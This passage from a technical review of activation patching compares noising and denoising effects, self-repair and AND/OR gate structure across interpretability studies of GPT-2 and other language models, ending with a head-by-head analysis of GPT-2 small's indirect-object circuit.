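Their improved method performed notably worse on the indirect object task when they judged it against denoising effects instead of noising effects, and they had no satisfactory explanation. A mismatch between the effect the method estimates and the effect it was judged against may have contributed. If the gradient comes from the clean run, it approximates the TIE, so INT counts as error when the target is the PIE.

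### Two meanings of "direct effect"

In mediation analysis, the input is the cause, and a direct effect is the part of its influence that does not pass through the component. Many interpretability papers instead treat the component as the cause. Its "direct effect" is then its contribution to the logits, excluding any effect through later components. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, and Lieberum and colleagues both use the term this way.

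This second quantity takes little compute. The final residual stream is a sum that includes every component's output at the last token. If the researcher holds the final normalisation factor σ fixed, a component with output h contributes W_U h/σ to the logits, where W_U is the matrix that converts the stream into logits. A single run therefore gives every component's contribution.

| Route | Name if the input is the cause | Name if the component is the cause |
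|---|---|---|
| From the input around the component | Direct effect (PDE or TDE) | – |
| Through the component, then by any route | Indirect effect (PIE or TIE) | Total effect |
| Through the component, then straight to the logits | Part of the indirect effect | Direct effect |
| Through the component, then through later components | Part of the indirect effect | Indirect effect |

The same patching result is thus an indirect effect in one vocabulary and a total effect in the other. Meng and colleagues use the first vocabulary in their footnote, where they describe the direct effect as flowing through components other than the mediator. Kramár and colleagues use the second when they split a patching effect into direct and indirect parts, although they cite Pearl for the split.

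*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* gives an example in which two parts of a head's effect have opposite signs. The head contributes 0.5 directly to the right answer, but ablating it lowers the output by only 0.2 because later components make up the other 0.3. The TIE is 0.2. The PDE is the TE minus 0.2, and calculating it does not use the direct contribution of 0.5.

McGrath and colleagues found that such compensation is widespread in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. They measured each layer's direct contribution on factual prompts, and then noised the layer with activations from 15 other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the direct contribution was larger than the effect of noising. They had expected the opposite, since noising a layer should also disrupt later layers that depend on it. The two measures correlated poorly except in the late layers. In one example,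 noising attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more than before. It also made late MLPs push down the model's preferred answer less than they normally do.

Lieberum and colleagues found the opposite case in Chinchilla 70B. Head 18 in layer 24, one of the 45 components with the largest direct contributions, had a far larger patching effect than expected from its direct contribution. It moves information about the correct option to the final token, where later heads use it to select the right letter. Kramár and colleagues point out that a component at an earlier token has no direct contribution, because the model makes its prediction from the final token. For example, one of GPT-2 small's heads for detecting repeated names acts at the second "John", so its direct contribution from that position is zero however much the answer depends on it.

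With σ fixed, the pure and total effects of a component's direct contribution are equal. Switching the component from its corrupted output h' to its clean output h directly changes the logits by W_U(h − h')/σ, whatever the bypass carries. When the metric is a logit difference, any gap between the component's PIE and TIE must therefore come from how later components respond to the patch, or from the final normalisation.

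## Redundant, jointly necessary and additive components

Noising the invented head has a larger effect than denoising it. Other components show the opposite pattern, and circuits with only two inputs can produce both patterns.

Suppose components A and B feed a later component C, and the output equals C. A and B are each 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt. In an OR circuit, C is 1 if at least one input is 1. In an AND circuit, C is 1 only if both inputs are 1. In an averaging circuit, C is (A + B)/2. The total effect is therefore 1 in all three circuits. The table gives the effects for A, with B as its bypass. The effects for B are the same.

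| | OR | AND | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with only A clean | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Output with only B clean | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| PIE (denoising A) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| TIE (noising A) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| PDE | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| TDE | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| INT | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Noising A in the OR circuit leaves B at 1, and B alone keeps C at 1. Noising B has no effect for the same reason, so a researcher who noises one component at a time would conclude that neither matters. Denoising either one reveals its effect, because each can switch C on by itself. In the AND circuit, denoising only A leaves B at 0, so C stays at 0, but noising either input switches C off.

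OR can be written as A + B − AB, and AND as AB. INT is the coefficient of AB, which is −1 for OR, 1 for AND and 0 for averaging.

Heimersheim and Nanda use the AND and OR circuits to explain why noising and denoising find different components. Both find C, since the whole effect runs through it, but denoising finds nothing else in the AND circuit and noising finds nothing else in the OR circuit. Their imaginary "Nobel Peace" model contains an AND gate, because its neuron needs both the copied "Nobel" and the word "Peace".

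They also suggest that AND structures can arise when a later head depends on an earlier one. This produces an AND gate only if the later head also depends on something else that the corruption removed. If the later head only passes on what the earlier one writes, restoring the earlier head restores both.

Reversing the comparison turns the OR circuit into an AND gate, because two inputs must be corrupted to produce the corrupted answer. It also turns the AND circuit into an OR gate.

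Most real components fall somewhere between these extremes. The hypothetical head, with a PIE of 1 and a TIE of 2.5, is closer to an input to an AND gate. A negative INT suggests redundancy instead, although Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that different relationships between heads can produce the same sign.

### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues found redundancy in GPT-2 small while checking their IOI circuit. Three heads, the Name Movers, copy the indirect object's name to the output. Ablating all three together lowered the logit difference by only 5%. Eight other heads, which they named Backup Name Movers, then had the largest direct influence on the answer. Four of these closely resembled the Name Movers, while the others copied both names or favoured the wrong one.

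Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. Wang and colleagues suspected that it came from dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. But McGrath and colleagues found it in a Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so self-repair does not require dropout. Compensation was strongest at the middle layers, where later layers restored about 70% of the logit lost to an ablation.

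Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates. A toy model from McGrath and colleagues shows where the comparison works and where it fails. The output is x + f, where x is a primary component that copies the input u, and f is a backup. The backup contributes 0 when x equals u, and u otherwise. Let u be 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one:

| | Primary x | Backup f | Output |
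|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted run | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Primary noised | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Primary denoised | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The primary component has a PIE of 1 and a TIE of 0, like an input to an OR gate, so denoising reveals it but noising misses it. The backup has the value 0 on both prompts, so patching it in either direction changes nothing. Denoising can reveal the backup only if it is already partly active on the clean prompt.

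*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this blind spot by measuring each head's ablation effect in the intact model and again after removing the primary heads, then ranking heads by how much the effect grows. In their IOI experiments, removing the three Name Movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68, so the backups were already partly active in the intact model.

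The ranking placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, slightly worse than chance. The method therefore depends on already knowing which primary heads to remove.

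Some self-repair comes from sources other than backups. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the compensation for the Name Movers to two heads that normally suppress the correct name and do so less once the Name Movers are removed. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* found that part of self-repair comes from the final normalisation. Ablating a head tends to shrink the residual stream, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and amplifies whatever remains. This made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, although the total amount of self-repair varied widely between tokens and sometimes exceeded the original contribution.

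Compensation also doesn't always create a gap between noising and denoising. In the same paper's example, one component adds x to a logit and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7x. Ablating the first component lowers the logit by only 0.3x, which counts as self-repair of 0.7x. But if the later component always subtracts 70% of x, the denoising effect is also 0.3x, and INT is zero. The two effects differ only if the later component's response also depends on the bypass.

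Recent evidence suggests that much self-repair may be proportional in this way. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the effect. The researchers moved these neurons' activations step by step from their clean values to their values on the opposite statement.

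Ahmad and colleagues found that 68 of the 81 later units they tested responded roughly linearly as the core neurons were weakened, whereas a backup that switches on would stay flat at first and then jump. Of these 68, 52 moved against the core neurons, so weakening the core either reduced their opposition to the answer or increased their support for it. On IOI in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the same pattern. They conclude that ablation releases an opposition already present in the intact model. Their main evidence comes from one task at one token position, and three of the IOI heads did not fit, so some heads may still behave like true backups.

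### Sorting connections into gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the AND/OR account to sort the connections in a circuit. It defines a gate as a receiver component together with the components that send it input. In an AND gate, the receiver is active only if all the senders are. In an OR gate, one active sender is enough. In an ADDER gate, the receiver sums its inputs, so each contributes independently, as in the averaging circuit.

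They show that noising recovers complete AND and ADDER gates but not complete OR gates, while denoising recovers complete OR and ADDER gates but not complete AND gates. What happens to the difficult gate depends on the search method:

| Search method | Example | Result for an OR gate under noising, or an AND gate under denoising |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | ACDC | Finds one input, which depends on the search order |
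| Gradient estimate | Edge attribution patching (EAP) | Finds neither input |
| Learned mask | EdgePruning | Finds one input, which depends on the mask's starting values |

A greedy search can find one OR input because it leaves rejected connections corrupted. If it noises A first, the output doesn't change, so the search discards A and leaves it at 0. Noising B then lowers the output, so the search keeps B. If it starts with B, it keeps A instead. EAP estimates the effect of each connection with all the others intact, so its estimates for A and B are both close to zero. EdgePruning optimises the circuit as a whole and needs only one of the two inputs to reproduce the output.

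Chen and colleagues confirmed these predictions in a one-layer transformer with two heads, each of which outputs 1 when active and 0 when ablated. Applying an activation function to their summed output x creates the gate. ReLU(x − 1) gives an AND gate, because it stays at 0 until both heads are active. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) gives an OR gate, because it reaches its maximum of 1 with one active head. The first function bends upwards, which produces a positive INT, and the second levels off, which produces a negative INT.

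To sort the connections in a real model, Chen and colleagues search for one circuit by noising and another by denoising, and then compare them:

- Connections found only by noising are AND connections.
- Connections found only by denoising are OR connections.
- Connections found by both are ADDER connections.

In this report's terms, AND connections have a large TIE and a small PIE, OR connections have a small TIE and a large PIE, and both effects are large for ADDER connections.

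The proofs assume that each gate's receiver affects the output directly. When gates are nested, noising and denoising can both miss components that affect the output. Suppose the output is 1 if A and B are both active, or if D and E are both active. Noising A changes nothing because D and E are still active, and denoising A changes nothing because B is still corrupted. All four inputs have a PIE, a TIE and an INT of zero, although the output depends entirely on them.

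### Tests on GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues applied ACDC, EAP and EdgePruning to GPT-2 small on the IOI, greater-than and agreement tasks. In the greater-than task, the model completes sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. In the agreement task, it completes phrases like "Many girls insulted" with "themselves".

They first checked the gate labels on IOI by removing either one or two connections to the same receiver, 30 times for each receiver. They measured the change in KL divergence, which compares the model's output probabilities before and after the removal. For AND connections, removing two had about the same effect as removing one, as expected if losing one input disables the gate. For ADDER connections, removing two had a much larger effect than removing one. Removing a single OR connection had little effect.

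The AND result is the most informative of these. Removing a connection is a noising patch, and the OR group consists of connections that the noising search left out, so a small effect was likely. The ADDER result doesn't confirm that the effects add exactly, because KL divergence isn't linear in the logits. It grows roughly with the square of small changes, so two equal changes that add in the logits produce about four times the KL divergence of one.

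Chen and colleagues also built combined circuits by scoring each connection on both patches. For ACDC they add the two changes in KL divergence, for EAP they add the two gradient estimates, and for EdgePruning they average two separately learned masks. They compared these with noising circuits of the same size, from 100 to 5,000 connections. Removing a combined circuit from the model damaged performance more than removing a noising circuit, and the difference was largest for EAP. The gate account predicts this, because removing a noising circuit leaves redundant OR inputs in the model.

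Combined circuits were also less random. Chen and colleagues repeated each search with 30 random seeds and counted the connections on which pairs of circuits differed. Noising circuits differed from each other more than combined circuits did, for every task, method and size. The table gives the average number of additional differences on IOI:

| Connections in the circuit | ACDC | EAP | EdgePruning |
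|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
| 5,000 | 127 | 14.5 | 509.5 |

The pattern fits the explanation for OR gates. ACDC and EdgePruning pick one redundant input more or less arbitrarily, while EAP usually picks neither, so its results should vary less.

Combined circuits were about as faithful as noising circuits (more faithful with EAP), and both were more faithful than denoising circuits. Faithfulness is how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's output when everything outside the circuit is corrupted. One input from each OR gate is enough to reproduce the output, so adding the others doesn't improve faithfulness. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to demonstrate an advantage over existing circuits. The additional connections matter more for disabling a behaviour, since leaving one OR input intact can preserve it.

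The gates that ACDC found on IOI were also consistent with the heads' known functions. OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, which suggests that these heads are interchangeable. AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions, such as heads that detect a repeated name and heads that record which word came before. ADDER gates contributed the most to the output, and one summed the outputs of the three Name Movers.

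The labels become unreliable if the two circuits differ in size. A noising circuit that is much larger than the denoising circuit contains ADDER connections that the smaller circuit lacks, and the comparison mislabels them as AND. If the denoising circuit is larger, the comparison mislabels ADDER connections as OR. Chen and colleagues kept an IOI noising circuit at 100 connections, varied the denoising circuit from 60 to 140, and found acceptable agreement when the sizes were about equal. They therefore use equal sizes throughout.

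If the noising and denoising circuits have the same number of connections, the number found only by noising must equal the number found only by denoising. The method then labels equal numbers of connections as AND and OR, regardless of how many of each the model contains.

The labels also depend on the minimum effect size for including a connection in a circuit. If the invented head were a single connection with a PIE of 1 and a TIE of 2.5, it would be an AND with a cutoff of 2 for both patches and an ADDER with a cutoff of 0.5, even though its INT is 1.5 in both cases.

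## How closely pure and total effects agree across tasks and models

In an AND or OR circuit, the pure and total effects of an input differ about as much as they can. In a real language model, early measurements by Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) suggested that the two almost coincide. Their paper, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, was one of the first attempts to apply mediation analysis to language models. Later work found close agreement on some tasks and very little on others.

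### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues studied how models link occupations to gender. Their first experiment combined 17 templates with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts such as "The nurse said that". The metric was the probability of the anti-stereotypical pronoun divided by that of the stereotypical one, which for a nurse meant "he" divided by "she". The intervention replaced "nurse" with "man", or "doctor" with "woman".

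In one worked example, the probabilities of "he" and "she" are 3.1% and 22.4% after "The nurse said that", but 31.5% and 2.4% after "The man said that". The ratio of "he" to "she" rises from 0.14 to 13.1. Effects are reported as proportional changes in this ratio, so the total effect is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

The second experiment used sentences from Winobias, a dataset for testing gender bias in how systems interpret pronouns. One prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" implies that "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" implies that she is the farmer. The metric was again the probability of the anti-stereotypical continuation divided by that of the stereotypical one. The intervention changed "she" to "he".

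The mediators were also different: neurons at the position of the profession word in the first experiment, and attention heads in the second. For the heads, Vig and colleagues patched only the attention weights from the pronoun to the other words, not each head's whole output.

In both experiments, the original sentence is the baseline, a', and the edited sentence is a. The two effects are

NDE = average of [Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a')] / Y(a')

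NIE = average of [Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a')] / Y(a').

The numerators are the PDE and the PIE, so both effects are pure and need not add up to the total effect. Still, Vig and colleagues found that their sum was close to the total effect for the ten heads with the largest indirect effects in GPT-2 small on Winobias, and also when they patched all heads together. They found a similar pattern for the top heads in Transformer-XL and XLNet, and called the result surprising for such nonlinear systems.

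### The condition behind the sum

To explain the result, Vig and colleagues give a condition under which the sum is exact:

Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')) = Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a').

The left side is the TIE and the right side is the PIE, so the condition is TIE = PIE, or INT = 0. Adding the PDE to both sides gives TE = PDE + PIE for each sentence. Dividing by Y(a') and averaging over sentences gives TE = NDE + NIE in their units.

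The average PIE and TIE can also match when the condition fails, if positive interactions on some sentences cancel negative ones on others. Vig and colleagues therefore compared the PIE and TIE for every head and every Winobias example. A line fitted to the results, with the PIE on the horizontal axis and the TIE on the vertical axis, had a slope of 1.04 and an intercept of 0.00.

This is good evidence that the two effects were similar overall. The fit was looser for individual cases, where the PIE left 22% of the variation in the TIE unexplained (R² = 0.78). One outlier, omitted from the plot, had a PIE of 0.60 and a TIE of 1.07.

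Comparing the sum of the pure effects with the total effect is a lenient test for a single head. The sum is off by INT, which may be small relative to the total effect but large relative to the head's own effect. For example, the average total effect in GPT-2 small on Winobias was 0.25. If a head had a PIE of 0.01 and a TIE of 0.03, its PDE would be 0.22, and the pure effects would add up to 0.23, or 92% of the total, even though the TIE is three times the PIE. Patching all heads together is a stricter test, because their joint indirect effect was larger than the direct effect in every version of GPT-2 except the smallest.

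When the patch covers all neurons, the sum is trivially exact. The patch then replaces the whole representation of the profession word in every layer, including its embedding. The two sentences differ only in that word, so no difference can bypass the patch. Inserting the "man" activations into the "nurse" run therefore reproduces the "man" output exactly, and the reverse patch reproduces the "nurse" output. The direct effects are zero, and the PIE and TIE both equal the total effect. This would be true of any network and any metric, as Vig and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote.

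### Rank correlations on five tasks

Vaidvanathan and colleagues made a broader comparison by averaging each head's TIE and PIE over many prompt pairs, ranking all the heads by each average, and calculating Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, between the two rankings. ρ is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when they have no tendency to agree or disagree. They ran every patch in full instead of estimating effects from gradients, so approximation error cannot explain the differences.

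Their IOI and greater-than prompts come from a published collection that also includes a gender-bias task, probably the one they used. *EAP-GP* (2025), a paper on finding circuits with gradients, describes the collection. Its gender-bias example changes "The banker wished that" to "The woman wished that" and uses the difference between the logits of "he" and "she" as the metric.

These are the results for GPT-2 small:

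| Task | Difference between the prompts | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI with swapped names | The two names exchange roles | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | "Man" or "woman" replaces the profession | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | The last two digits of the first year become 01 | 0.513 |
| IOI with pABC | Unrelated names replace all the names | 0.509 |

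On the last two tasks, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found even lower correlations in larger models. GPT-2 medium had the minimum for IOI, 0.15, and GPT-2 XL had the minimum for greater-than, 0.10. When correlations are this low, a head's rank under noising barely helps predict its rank under denoising.

They also tested models from the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, and none had values below these two minimums. They left out greater-than for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, which don't produce a two-digit year ending as a single token. Size alone doesn't determine the disagreement, since the lowest value for IOI came from GPT-2 medium rather than the much larger GPT-2 XL.

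### Similar prompts or symmetrical ones?

Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute the pattern to how similar the two prompts are in meaning. Similar prompts should produce small changes in a component and its bypass, which limits INT according to the curvature formula. This is plausible for pABC, which replaces every name. But the number of changed words can't explain the pattern, because the prompts for subject-verb agreement, gender bias and greater-than all differ in one place, and their correlations range from 0.996 to 0.513. A better test would measure how far each edit moves the activations.

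In an interpolation experiment on six IOI heads, INT grew roughly in proportion to how far a head's patched activation moved towards its corrupted value. The sign of INT depended on the head's role. It was negative for a Name Mover and positive for a head that suppresses the subject's name.

This confirms that a larger change in the component produces a larger interaction. It doesn't show that the two patches agree better when the component changes less, because the pure effect also shrinks. If moving the activation a tenth of the way cuts both INT and the PIE to a tenth, the ratio of the TIE to the PIE stays the same. For the patches to agree better, the bypass also has to change less, but the experiment kept the bypass's change at full size.

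Symmetry could also explain the two highest correlations. If each prompt in a pair serves as the clean one equally often, INT averages to zero for every head, so the average PIE equals the average TIE.

Swapping names is symmetrical, and so is subject-verb agreement if the dataset changes singular to plural as often as plural to singular. The other three tasks are asymmetrical because the starting year always becomes 01, the profession always becomes "man" or "woman", and the pABC prompt never contains a repeated name. The correlations are above 0.9 for the symmetrical tasks and between 0.5 and 0.6 for the asymmetrical ones.

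Both explanations may be partly right. Averaging the absolute value of INT over individual pairs would help distinguish them. A small average for swapped names would mean that the prompts produce little interaction, while a large one would mean that the high correlation comes from cancellation. The Winobias fit is more informative here because Vig and colleagues compared the effects sentence by sentence, so interactions of opposite sign could not cancel before the comparison.

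### Reconciling the two results on gender bias

A correlation of 0.603 seems inconsistent with effects that nearly add up. Vaidvanathan and colleagues explain the earlier result by the small changes between Winobias pairs, which differ in a single pronoun. But replacing "banker" with "woman" also changes a single word, so the explanation needs more detail.

In GPT-2 small, on average, changing the pronoun in Winobias sentences raised Vig and colleagues' metric by 25%, while changing the profession in their other dataset multiplied it by about 113. The additivity result for heads comes only from the Winobias sentences.

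The position of the edit also matters. GPT-2 processes each word using only that word and the ones before it. The pronoun is the last word of the Winobias prompt, so the two runs differ only at that word. A profession comes near the start of its prompt, so changing it can alter the activations at every later word. A head that reads from those words may then have a different query, keys and values, and these changes can multiply each other in more ways.

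Even within Winobias, the amount of interaction may depend on how the prompt is edited. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) notes that researchers can define the second prompt for this task in many ways, and that each isolates only part of the circuit for working out whom a pronoun refers to. The finding that the effects are nearly additive therefore applies to one kind of edit, not to gender bias in general.

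Vig and colleagues used attention weights as the mediator, whereas Vaidvanathan and colleagues used the outputs of heads. A head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, so patching only the weights leaves those vectors on the path that bypasses the mediator. In general, this could create an interaction between the weights and the value vectors inside the head.

On Winobias, however, the value vectors for all the words before the pronoun are the same in both runs, so the two kinds of patch at the pronoun differ only in the pronoun's own value vector. The choice of mediator probably matters less here than it would for a word near the start of the sentence.

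The earlier metric was a ratio of probabilities, while a logit difference is the logarithm of such a ratio. For small effects, the choice between them makes little difference. If a component multiplies the ratio by 1.05 and the paths around it independently multiply it by 1.2, together they multiply it by 1.26. The pure effects of 0.05 and 0.2 then add up to 0.25, close to the total effect of 0.26.

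The choice of scale matters a great deal for large effects. If the component multiplies the ratio by 10 and the bypass multiplies it by 11.3, the total effect is 112, but the pure effects are only 9 and 10.3. On the logit scale, neither example has any interaction. Switching from ratios to logit differences therefore removes a source of interaction that would be severe for edits to professions. The switch is thus unlikely to have caused the lower agreement.

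Vig and colleagues also tried three other metrics and found broadly consistent patterns. Those results cover indirect and total effects, but don't show whether direct and indirect effects still add up.

**The measure of agreement.** Additivity and rank correlation can give opposite verdicts on the same heads. Here are five invented heads in a model with a total effect of 4:

| Head | PIE | TIE | INT | Rank by PIE | Rank by TIE |
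|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.02 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.03 | 0.00 | −0.03 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 5 | 2 |

INT is never more than 0.03, so the pure direct and indirect effects of every head add up to within 1% of the total. But ρ is exactly 0, because the four minor heads appear in reverse order and each counts as much as head A. If the TIE were three times the PIE for every head, ρ would be 1 even though the pure effects would not add up to the total.

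Real models may resemble the table, since Vig and colleagues found that a few heads accounted for most of the effect on Winobias. The value of 0.603 could come largely from differences in how the two effects rank heads that hardly matter, or from disagreement about the important ones. On IOI with pABC, the head with the largest PIE ranks only twelfth by TIE, so at least some of the disagreement involves an important head.

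The two results are therefore compatible, and the difference between the datasets probably explains much of the gap. Running both patches on both datasets, with the same mediator and metric, would show how much of the gap remains.

### Compiled models and benchmarks

Interaction is much rarer in models compiled with Tracr. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested the 129 Tracr programs in InterpBench, which is used to evaluate interpretability methods on models with known circuits. In 99 of them, INT was smaller than 0.00001 for every component and input pair. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output.

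Tracr keeps program variables separate, so an interaction can occur only if some operation combines the patched variable with another variable that the input change also affects.

For example, a program might output 1 if a text has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and 0 otherwise. If the clean text has two of each and the corrupted text has three of each, both outputs are 1. Patching only the count of opening brackets from either text into the other makes the counts unequal, and the output falls to 0. The PIE is −1, the TIE is 1 and INT is 2, although the total effect is zero. A program that only looks up or copies one variable at a time has no step that compares two variables like this.

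In the 99 programs without interaction, noising and denoising give the same effect for every component. A benchmark built on these programs can't show that noising misses redundant components or that denoising misses components that work only in combination. A method can therefore identify every component correctly in these programs and still fail on GPT-2 small, where the choice of patch changes which heads appear important. The 30 programs with some interaction are more useful for detecting such failures, and reporting their scores separately would keep results on the other 99 from obscuring those failures.

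## Pure and total effects of the heads in GPT-2's IOI circuit

When the corrupted prompts come from pABC, the PIE and TIE rankings of GPT-2 small's heads on IOI correlate at only about 0.5. Researchers already know what many of these heads do, so IOI is a good task for finding out which heads rank differently under the two effects, and why.

### Seven groups of heads

Wang and colleagues sorted the 26 heads of their circuit into seven groups. In the table, L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting both from zero. S1 and S2 are the first and second "John", and the last token is the "to" after which the model predicts a name.

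| Group | Heads | Acts at | Attends mainly to | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | L2H2, L4H11 | The token after S1 | S1 | Which name came just before |
| Duplicate Token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | S2 | S1 | Where the name first occurred |
| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | S2 | The token after S1 | Where the name first occurred |
| S-Inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | Last token | S2 | A signal to avoid the repeated name |
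| Name Mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | Last token | The indirect object | That name, to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | L10H7, L11H10 | Last token | The indirect object | The opposite of that name |
| Backup Name Mover | Eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | Last token | Varies | Mostly names |

At the second "John", the Duplicate Token and Induction heads detect that the name has occurred before, and where. The Induction heads rely on the Previous Token heads, which mark the word after the first "John" as following that name. The S-Inhibition heads carry the information about the repeated name to the last token, where it enters the Name Movers' queries and reduces their attention to "John". The Name Movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

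### Effects head by head

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the PIE, TIE and INT of all 144 heads on 1,000 pairs of clean and pABC prompts. These are their averages for nine heads, in units of logit difference, with ranks from the most positive effect to the most negative:

| Head | Group | PIE | TIE | INT | Rank by PIE | Rank by TIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name Mover | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 | 1 | 12 |
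| L9H6 | Name Mover | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 | 2 | 142 |
| L10H10 | Backup Name Mover | 0.481 | 0.113 | −0.368 | 4 | 20 |
| L9H0 | Backup Name Mover | 0.076 | −0.024 | −0.100 | 12 | 128 |
| L8H6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 | 1.214 | 1.236 | 133 | 1 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.082 | 1.062 | 19 | 2 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate Token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| L4H11 | Previous Token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 62 | 7 |
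| L10H7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | 0.365 | 144 | 144 |

### Name Movers contribute less in the clean run

Restoring L9H9 alone raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than two-thirds of the average of 3.56 on clean sentences. Corrupting the same head in the clean run lowers it by only 0.294. Restoring L9H6 raises the logit difference by 1.085, but corrupting it in the clean run also raises the logit difference, by 0.473, so a researcher who only used noising would conclude that this Name Mover harms the task.

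Vaidyanathan and colleagues call this pattern backup compensation. INT is negative for all three Name Movers and for the four backup heads that most resemble them.

The behaviour of later heads explains much of the pattern. *Copy Suppression* found that when a Name Mover predicts a name, Negative Name Movers attend more to that name's earlier occurrence and lower its logit, while backup heads attend less to the name and so copy it less. Corrupting L9H9 in the clean run weakens the prediction of "Mary", so the negative heads suppress "Mary" less and the backup heads copy it more. Both changes make up for some of the loss.

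Denoising inserts L9H9's prediction of "Mary" into the corrupted run, where the sentence is about Alice, Bob and Charlie. The later heads have no "Mary" to attend to, so they probably can't suppress the prediction in the usual way, and most of it reaches the output.

If later heads cause the difference, heads near the end of the model should have less interaction, and the full results for the circuit fit this. INT cancels between 89% and 144% of the PIE for L9H9, L9H6 and L9H0, but only 43% to 77% for the five layer-10 heads with the same pattern. Layer-9 heads have both Negative Name Movers, L10H7 and L11H10, after them, while layer-10 heads have only L11H10 because L10H7 runs in parallel with them. For the three circuit heads in layer 11, the last layer, INT is within about 0.02 of zero. The backup head L9H7 is an exception, with a positive INT of 0.181.

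The small interactions in layer 11 also suggest that self-repair through the final normalisation, which *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* found, plays a minor role here. This self-repair depends on the residual stream shrinking, and a pABC patch may barely change the stream's size because it inserts the head's output from a similar sentence.

### Early heads contribute only in the clean run

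L8H6 has the largest TIE of all 144 heads, but its PIE is close to zero. The Duplicate Token, Previous Token and Induction heads show the same pattern, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues call context-specific. The other three S-Inhibition heads also show it, with somewhat larger PIEs of 0.13 to 0.25.

Noising L8H6 weakens the signal that reduces the Name Movers' attention to "John". They attend to "John" more and "Mary" less, and the logit difference falls by 1.214. Denoising L8H6 restores the signal in the corrupted run, but the only names in that prompt are Alice, Bob and Charlie. Whichever of these the Name Movers copy, the logits of "Mary" and "John" hardly change.

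Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the early heads' low PIEs to the fact that a pABC sentence has no repeated name to detect. This explains why noising has an effect, since the corrupted activation lacks the information that a name occurred twice. But it doesn't fully explain why denoising has none, because the inserted activation comes from the clean run and already contains that information.

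The missing names are a better explanation. Restoring L5H5 should signal to the later heads that the repeated name is the second one in the sentence. That name is Bob in the corrupted sentence, so the Name Movers might raise the logit of "Alice" relative to "Bob". A metric that compares "Mary" with "John" cannot detect this. The logit of "Alice" minus the logit of "Bob" in the same patched run would show whether the restored signal has any effect.

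A mismatch later in the sentence also blocks the effect of restoring a Previous Token head. L4H11's clean activation records that the word after the second name follows "John", and an Induction head finds that information by matching it with a later "John". The corrupted sentence has "Charlie" in that later position, so the match fails and the Induction head doesn't pass the restored information on.

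### Negative heads do less harm in the clean run

L10H7 lowers the logit difference in both contexts. Inserting its clean activation into the corrupted run lowers the difference by 1.614, and removing that activation from the clean run raises it by 1.249. Other heads therefore offset 0.365 of L10H7's negative effect in the clean run.

L11H10 probably does much of this. L10H7 and L11H10 both suppress names that the model is about to repeat, so when L10H7 stops suppressing "Mary", L11H10 has a stronger prediction to suppress. *Copy Suppression* found this kind of backup between the two heads on ordinary web text. No attention head comes after L11H10, and its PIE (−0.849) and TIE (−0.828) are almost equal.

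INT is positive for both L8H6 and L10H7, because the clean context makes L8H6 useful and L10H7 less harmful. A reader needs the PIE as well as INT to tell these two cases apart.

### Heads that each ranking leaves out

Suppose a researcher keeps the 26 highest-ranked heads, the same number as in the published circuit. Comparing the two rankings with the circuit gives:

| Group | Heads in the circuit | In the top 26 by PIE | In the top 26 by TIE |
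|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Induction | 4 | 1 | 4 |
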